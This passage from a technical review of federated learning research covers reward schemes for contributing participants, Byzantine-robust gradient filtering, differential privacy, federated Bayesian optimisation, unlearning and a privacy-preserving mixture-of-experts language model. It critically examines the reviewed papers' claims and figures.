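A participant that the server draws receives the complete latest model, trains it and returns an update. The rest keep their older copies. If a participant has a probability q of being in a given round, its copy is on average (1 − q)/q rounds old, which is one round for q = 0.5 and nine for q = 0.1. (The paper gives (1 − q)/q², which is too large but ranks the participants in the same order.)

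Every participant has some chance of being selected, and being selected once brings a participant fully up to date, so errors do not build up as they do with missing entries. Lin and colleagues prove that participants with higher scores can expect to reach a good model sooner. They also prove asymptotic equality, meaning that as the required precision increases, the number of rounds needed grows at the same rate for every participant. This holds as long as the weakest participant's copy does not stay out of date for longer than the shared model takes to converge.

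They tested the method with 30 participants on images, share-trading data and electricity demand, adding different amounts of noise to each participant's data. The correlation between data quality and reward was between 0.38 and 0.68, compared with 0.06 to 0.56 for the 2021 scheme. On MNIST, average accuracy over training was 61.1%, and the worst-off participant reached 60.3%, compared with 48.5% and 43.7% under the 2021 scheme. When five participants learned to play Atari games, those with better data received better rewards in five of six settings.

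The paper recommends values of β from 1/150 to 1, but in its own results the correlations are below 0.2 on every dataset when β is 1/10 or higher, so the useful range looks much narrower.

Lin and colleagues also assume that participants follow the procedure and that the distribution of each participant's data does not change over time. The first assumption matters because, once the server has fixed the scores, a hospital could send careless updates for the rest of training without lowering its score.

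### Sharing more of the others' updates

Wu and colleagues let participants that contribute more benefit from more of the other participants' updates. A hospital that contributes extra data, for example, gains from that data and also from a larger share of everyone else's updates. This second gain gives it a reason to keep contributing past the point where it would stop in ordinary federated learning.

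Measuring contributions against the largest one would create a loophole. Suppose ten identical hospitals would each contribute 1,000 records if they trained alone. They could settle on 100 each, and since all of them would tie for the largest contribution, all would receive everything. The joint model would then learn from only 1,000 records. Wu and colleagues avoid this with a fixed ceiling C. A participant with contribution c(i) receives the fraction

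g(i) = min(c(i)/C, 1)^(1 − κ)

of the others' updates, where κ (kappa) is a number from 0 to 1. A hospital at a quarter of the ceiling gets 25% of the updates at κ = 0, 50% at κ = 0.5 and all of them at κ = 1. Contributions above the ceiling earn nothing more.

In each round, the server picks that fraction of the other updates at random, averages them with the participant's own, and sends back the result. The participants' models gradually diverge. This causes problems even for the strongest participants, because weak participants compute their updates on poor models and the server averages those updates into what it sends the others.

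To stop this, the server maintains a reference model. In each round, every participant receives the reference model instead of its usual reward with a small probability q. Wu and colleagues prove that, with this addition, all the models approach the best possible one as the number of rounds grows, provided the reward fractions do not shrink too fast. The proof assumes a loss with a single bowl-shaped minimum, so it does not directly cover neural networks.

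Their experiments had 50 participants and 29 combinations of dataset and data division. The new method had the highest fairness correlation in 15 of the 29 combinations. In 24, it had the highest or joint-highest proportion of participants whose models were at least as accurate as the ones they could have trained alone. When the researchers divided CIFAR-10 evenly, the new method raised accuracy by an average of 11.4 percentage points over training alone, while the 2021 scheme lowered it by 1.3 points. The 2021 paper reported a rise from 46% to about 61% with ten participants, so sparsified rewards may work less well in larger groups.

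The fairness comparison is biased towards the new method, however, because Wu and colleagues gave it each participant's accuracy when training alone as the measure of contribution, and fairness is the correlation with that same accuracy. In a more even comparison on CIFAR-10, both methods used the cosine score. The new method still did better when participants had different classes (0.69 against 0.46, and 0.62 against 0.31) or different amounts of data (0.81 against 0.73). With evenly divided data, both scored −0.03, whereas the new method had scored 0.59 when it was given the accuracies in advance.

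The main comparisons also set q to 0, which switches off the reference model that the convergence proof depends on. In a separate test on CIFAR-100, a harder image dataset, raising q from 0 to the recommended 0.01 reduced the fairness correlation from 0.88 to 0.61.

### What incentive remains if everyone ends up equal

Both later methods reward participants that contribute more by giving them better models during training, and a participant that leaves early misses the best model. Getting a better model sooner is valuable when people use the model before training ends, as in share trading or forecasting electricity demand, but much less so for a hospital that wants one finished model and can wait for it.

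Strong participants' advantage over the others may also be small. In Lin and colleagues' MNIST test, the worst-placed participant was less than one percentage point below the average. The weakest participant would have reached 27.9% by training alone, so it gained more than 30 points by joining. Strong participants still have a reason to join, because their models improved too, but they have little reason to contribute more than they must. If the participants compete with one another, the strongest may not be willing to help the rest in return for a lead of under a point.

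Free riders could also exploit Wu and colleagues' reference model. At q = 0.01, a participant that contributes almost nothing has a 63% chance of receiving it at least once within 100 rounds, and a 95% chance within 300. Wu and colleagues note that a free rider's model gets worse again afterwards, but the free rider could save the good copy and leave. Late in training, that copy might be nearly as good as the final model.

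The timing of rewards also matters. *Carpe Diem*, a 2025 paper, designs incentives around critical learning periods, the early stretches of training when contributions matter most. Lin and colleagues' method gives no special reward during its measuring phase, which covers those same early rounds. They argue that participants will share willingly then because the model is not yet very competitive.

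Other researchers keep a lasting difference in what participants receive. *Aequa* (Tastan, Horváth and Nandakumar, 2025) uses networks that can run at several widths and gives wider versions to participants that contribute more. Pan and colleagues combine sparsified updates with payments. These can be negative for participants that harm the model, and they include compensation for those whose contributions come late. Payments can preserve an incentive even when the models end up equal, but someone has to fund them, and this difficulty led Low's group to use models as rewards.

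## Protection against faulty participants and loss of privacy

Most of the reward schemes for federated training assume that participants follow the agreed procedure. But a hospital's software can fail, or an attacker can take over its computers, and a server that simply averages what it receives has no defence. Suppose five hospitals report a quantity whose true value is 0. If three send −0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and the two faulty ones each send 9, the average is 3.64.

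*Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2021) studies faulty participants in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) by trying actions and collecting rewards. Each agent tries the current policy in its own copy of the environment. It then sends the server a gradient, the direction of change in the policy that would raise its rewards, and keeps the record of its trials to itself. Some agents may be Byzantine, meaning they can send anything, including updates designed to do damage. The server does not know which agents these are.

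### How the server filters updates

The filter assumes that every honest gradient lies within a distance σ of the true one, so no two honest gradients are more than 2σ apart. In each round the server does three things:

1. It finds every gradient that has more than half of all the gradients, counting itself, within 2σ.
2. It averages these and takes the gradient nearest to the average as the centre.
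3. It discards every gradient more than 2σ from the centre and averages the rest.

In the example, let σ be 1. Each honest value has three of the five values within reach, while each broken one has only two. The centre is 0.1, so the server drops both 9s and averages the rest to get 0.07. If three of the five hospitals had sent 9, they would have formed the majority and the server would have dropped the honest values. The guarantee therefore requires fewer than half of the agents to be faulty or hostile.

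(The server first tries a tighter threshold, which shrinks as the agents run more trials per round. It falls back on 2σ only if the tighter threshold leaves too few agents.)

Attackers can still get through by staying close to the honest values. If the two bad hospitals send 2 instead of 9, the server keeps all five values and gets 0.84. When many attackers coordinate, they can also make the filter drop an honest agent, although Fan and colleagues argue that this never happens and that anything the filter lets through lies within 3σ of the truth. Suppose five honest agents send −1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and four attackers send 1.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 2.5. The server then takes the attacker's 1.5 as the centre and drops the honest −1. The damage is still limited because the centre always lies within 2σ of some honest gradient, but the limit is looser than the paper states.

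### What more agents gain

For a fixed target, the number of trials each agent needs is proportional, leaving out constants, to

1/K^(2/3) + α^(4/3)

where K is the number of agents and α is the fraction that are faulty. With eight honest agents, each needs about a quarter of the trials it would need alone, although the eight together run twice as many. The second term does not shrink as K grows. If a tenth of the agents are always faulty, recruiting more of them eventually stops helping.

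Fan and colleagues tested the method on three simulated control tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and making a robot run. In the main test, three of ten agents sent random numbers, acted at random or reversed their gradients. Federated versions of two standard methods did worse than a single agent training alone, and did not learn at all when the faulty agents acted at random. The filtered method did about as well as with ten honest agents, and only slightly worse against attackers that knew how the filter worked.

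These agents all faced the same task, whereas hospitals have different patients. This filter could also flag the honest hospital with the rare disease, which got a low cosine score in the earlier example. The server also runs its own trials between rounds to refine the policy. That is easy with a simulator, but a server that coordinates hospitals has no patients on whom to run trials.

### Why local data can still leak

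Even when every participant behaves well, an update can reveal whose data produced it. Suppose a hospital updates a linear model on one patient, who is 70 and has HIV. The model's inputs are a constant 1, the patient's age, and a 1 if the patient has HIV. The gradient of the squared error is the prediction error multiplied by the inputs, so an error of −0.2 gives (−0.2, −14, −0.2). Anyone who sees this gradient can divide it by its first entry to recover the inputs, (1, 70, 1).

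Updates that combine many patients' data are harder to decode, but *PC-MoE* (Zhang, Ding and Low, 2025) cites several attacks that reconstruct training data from the full gradients of neural networks. The finished model can also leak information. *INO-SGD* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of membership inference attacks, which try to work out from a model whether a particular record was in its training data.

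Differential privacy limits such leaks by making the output partly random. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ

for every set of possible outputs S and every two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record. In the user-level version, the datasets differ in all the data of one user. Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger privacy. Suppose δ is 0 and an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient is in the data. Seeing the output can raise that to at most 52% if ε is 0.1, 73% if ε is 1, and 99.3% if ε is 5.

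### Searching together for the best setting

Low's group applied differential privacy to Bayesian optimisation, which looks for the best setting of a process that is slow or expensive to test, in as few trials as possible. After each trial, it updates a Gaussian process model and uses the model to choose the next setting. Phone users, for example, might each want the best training settings for their own keyboard's word predictor. Their ideal settings differ, but one user's trials may still help another.

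A Gaussian process has no fixed list of weights that agents could exchange in place of their trial results. Dai, Low and Jaillet (2020), in *Federated Bayesian Optimization via Thompson Sampling*, therefore approximate it with a linear model with M weights. Each agent draws one random set of weights that is plausible given its results, and sends only that set. The receiving agent chooses its next setting using either its own model or another agent's weights. It relies increasingly on its own model as the search continues, so misleading weights from agents with different needs have less effect over time.

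Two methods that Dai and colleagues adapted for comparison need M + M² numbers from each agent. With M = 100, that is 10,100 numbers, compared with 100 for the new method. The new method also found good settings faster in tests on landmine detection and on recognising people's activities from Google Glass and phone sensors. But Dai and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might still infer private information from the weights.

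The following year the same researchers added noise. In *Differentially Private Federated Bayesian Optimization with Distributed Exploration* (Dai, Low and Jaillet, 2021), every agent sends its weights to a central server, which does the following in each round:

1. It selects each agent with probability q.
2. It shrinks any list of weights whose length exceeds a limit.
3. It averages the selected lists, adds Gaussian noise and broadcasts the result.

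The second step caps how far one agent can move the average, so the noise can hide whether that agent took part. The agents must trust the server, which receives their weights before adding the noise. To recover some performance, the server also divides the possible settings into regions and starts each agent in one of them. It sends out a separate average for each region, at first counting the agents that started there more heavily.

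In a simulation with 200 agents, selecting 15%, 25% or 50% of them per round gave an ε of 5.9, 9.9 or 20.1, respectively, after 40 rounds. With 25% selected, increasing the noise by half reduced ε from 9.9 to 5.2. Stronger privacy generally slowed the search, but in tests with landmine, phone-sensor and handwriting data, agents still did better with the private method than by searching alone, even when ε was below 10.

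Dai and colleagues describe an ε below 10 as a small privacy loss, but an ε of 5.9 could let an attacker's certainty rise from 50% to 99.7%. They also set δ to 1/N^1.1 for N agents, which is about 0.025 for the 29 landmine fields. A procedure that published everyone's data 2.5% of the time, and otherwise published nothing, would satisfy that δ. These are upper limits, and a real attacker might learn far less, but the formal guarantee is weak for a federation the size of a group of hospitals.

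### Putting a price on privacy

A hospital with sensitive records may want more protection than the other parties. In *Incentives in Private Collaborative Machine Learning* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), each party chooses its own ε, and a party that chooses a stronger privacy guarantee receives a lower reward on average. Without this penalty, parties could ask for more noise than they need, which would make everyone's model worse.

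Each party condenses its data into a sufficient statistic, a short list of totals that holds everything the model can learn from the data. It adds noise to the totals before sending them, so even the mediator never sees the clean ones. The mediator then values a coalition by

v(S) = KL( p(θ | o_S) ‖ p(θ) )

where o_S stands for the coalition's noisy totals and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far those totals move the model's beliefs away from the prior. On average this equals the information gain that the group used in 2020.

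In the earlier one-parameter example, a hospital's three records had a value of 0.69. If the hospital adds noise of variance 6 to the total of those records, it carries as much information as one clean record, and its expected value falls to 0.35. The mediator must account for the noise when it updates the model. When the researchers treated noisy totals as clean, a party with very strong privacy could get the highest value, because large random errors looked like surprising data.

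The mediator sets the rewards with the 2020 rule, including its setting ρ. Each reward is a set of posterior samples, which are versions of the model drawn at random from those that the data make plausible. For a party that has earned less, the mediator draws from

q(θ) ∝ p(θ) × p(D | θ)^κ

with κ between 0 and 1. At κ = 1 the samples reflect all the data, and at κ = 0 they reflect only the prior. In the one-parameter model, κ = 0.4 makes fifteen clean records count as six. Samples made this way predicted better than samples made by adding more noise. They also do not weaken anyone's privacy, because the mediator computes them from totals that are already noisy.

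In tests with three parties, the researchers varied the second party's ε from 0.004 to 12.5 and held the others at 0.2. As its privacy weakened, the second party went from least to most valuable, even though the third had more data. Joining also gave it a better model than it could train on its own noisy totals, but a hospital that needs no added noise for its own use might do better alone with its clean records.

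The scheme may give the worst models to the hospitals with the most sensitive data. A hospital that treats a stigmatised disease may need strong privacy to protect its patients, but the mediator cannot tell from ε alone whether a party needs privacy or merely prefers it, so the scheme penalises the hospital as if it were overcautious. Sim and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest lowering ρ, which brings the rewards closer together. They also worry that parties might give up too much privacy to get a better model, and suggest that the mediator set a maximum ε. Both remedies are reasonable, but lowering ρ also weakens the penalty for asking for too much privacy.

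### When stronger privacy means worse predictions

The same patients can lose out even when everyone uses one model. Tian and colleagues consider a model owner who collects records from many data owners and gives each the privacy level it asks for. The usual method reduces the influence of records with stricter privacy requirements on the model, either by sampling them less often or by putting a lower cap on their gradients.

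This matters when groups of patients pull the model in different directions. Tian and colleagues show that a small enough training step reduces the expected error for both groups if

1 + cos(angle) × (influence of the less private group / influence of the more private group)

is above a certain positive threshold. The angle is the one between the two groups' gradients, and a group's influence is its sampling rate times its number of records times its gradient cap. If the cosine is −0.5 and the less private group has four times the influence, the result is −1, so training may make predictions worse for the more private group. In a test on CIFAR-10 images, the privacy budget ran out before the more private groups had recovered from this early setback.

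INO-SGD ranks the records in each batch by prediction error and gives less weight to those that the model already predicts well, which tend to come from owners who ask for less privacy. Giving the private records more weight instead would break the privacy promise, and reducing the influence of all the other records would waste information their owners are willing to share. INO-SGD lowers the weights gradually over a stretch of fixed length at the bottom of the ranking. This keeps the total effect of one record, including its effect on the weights of others, within its owner's limit. Dropping the records outright would also break the promise, since adding one record could change which others the model owner drops.

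In tests on image datasets, accuracy rose by about 10% for the more private owners, and overall accuracy stayed the same or improved slightly. According to one caption in the paper, the less private owners lost nothing, but Tian and colleagues report in the text that the model recognised moderately fewer of those owners' images. The method helps future patients who resemble the private owners, but it does not change what a hospital receives under a scheme that gives smaller rewards for stronger privacy.

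### Leaving a federation

A hospital may also want to withdraw its data, or the others may want to remove a hospital that turns out to be malicious. Deleting that hospital's updates is not enough, because every later update started from a model they had influenced. *Efficient Exact Unlearning for Federated Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) defines unlearning as exact if the resulting model has the same probability distribution as one retrained from scratch without the removed data. Such retraining is slow, and *Federated Unlearning in the Wild* (2025) notes that exact methods typically require every participant to take part in retraining.

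In *MMT*, Zhang, Bui and colleagues (2026) propose two methods, BMT and MMT, that prepare for participants' departures. In BMT, each participant trains a local model in isolation. When one participant leaves, the server combines the others' isolated models into a new starting point for federated training. The removal is complete because those models were never trained on the departed participant's data.

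Isolated models cannot capture what participants learn from one another, so MMT trains small federated models on separate subsets of participants. Suppose twelve hospitals form six pairs, and each pair trains its own model. If a hospital leaves, the server discards its pair's model and combines the other five. No pair can start from the shared model, because the pair's model would then carry the influence of every hospital.

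Larger subsets capture more of what the hospitals can learn together, but each departure then removes a larger share of the available models. With two groups of six, one hospital's exit would remove half. The participants also have to train and store the extra models before anyone has asked to leave. According to the abstract on the group's *Publications* page, both methods improved performance after unlearning across several types of data and model.

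*FedSGT* (2025) takes a related approach, confining each group's influence to small add-on modules that the server can switch off without retraining. But these methods don't let the server recall copies of the old model that other hospitals already hold, which is a particular problem when the hospitals received those copies as rewards.

### Sharing a large language model

With large language models, a participant may also lack the memory to train the whole model. Zhang, Ding and Low designed PC-MoE for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token (a word or part of one) through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Each participant keeps its own data, a share of the experts and its own copy of the rest of the model. When a token must go through an expert that another participant holds, the first participant sends over the model's intermediate values for that token, and the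 other runs the expert. During training, gradients travel back along the same path.

The researchers fine-tuned a model with eight parties and tested it on seven language benchmarks.

| Training method | Average accuracy | Average peak memory per party |
|---|---|---|
| Each party alone | 38.1% | 31.8 GB |
| All data in one place | 40.7% | 31.7 GB |
| PC-MoE | 40.1% | 10.7 GB |

These accuracies are plain averages of the seven results, and the averages printed in the paper are up to half a point higher. More than half of the gain over training alone came from one benchmark, SuperGLUE, where accuracy rose from 39.1% to 46.3%. On MMLU-Redux, PC-MoE did slightly worse than training alone. The memory saving was more consistent, at about two-thirds on average and at least half on every benchmark.

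The privacy claim assumes a semi-honest threat model, in which parties follow the protocol but may pool what they see. Zhang and colleagues also assume that each extra colluder makes a coalition less likely by a fixed factor, and that the choice of expert does not depend on who holds it. With eight parties, two active experts per token and a factor of one half, they estimate that the risk is a quarter of that for a fully shared model. This estimate is not a differential privacy guarantee, and it would be too low if, for example, three of the hospitals had the same owner.

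The researchers also tried to reconstruct training text from the gradients of every expert layer, which is more than they expect an attacker to see in practice. On three datasets, the attack recovered between 2% and 8% of individual words and no two-word sequences. However, the parties also see the intermediate values that pass forward through their experts, and the researchers did not try to reconstruct text from those. They therefore claim more than their evidence supports when they describe PC-MoE as "fully robust against reconstruction attacks".

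The threat model also leaves out a party that deliberately returns wrong results from its experts. Since the parties keep using one another's experts after training, a party that leaves can remove part of everyone's model.
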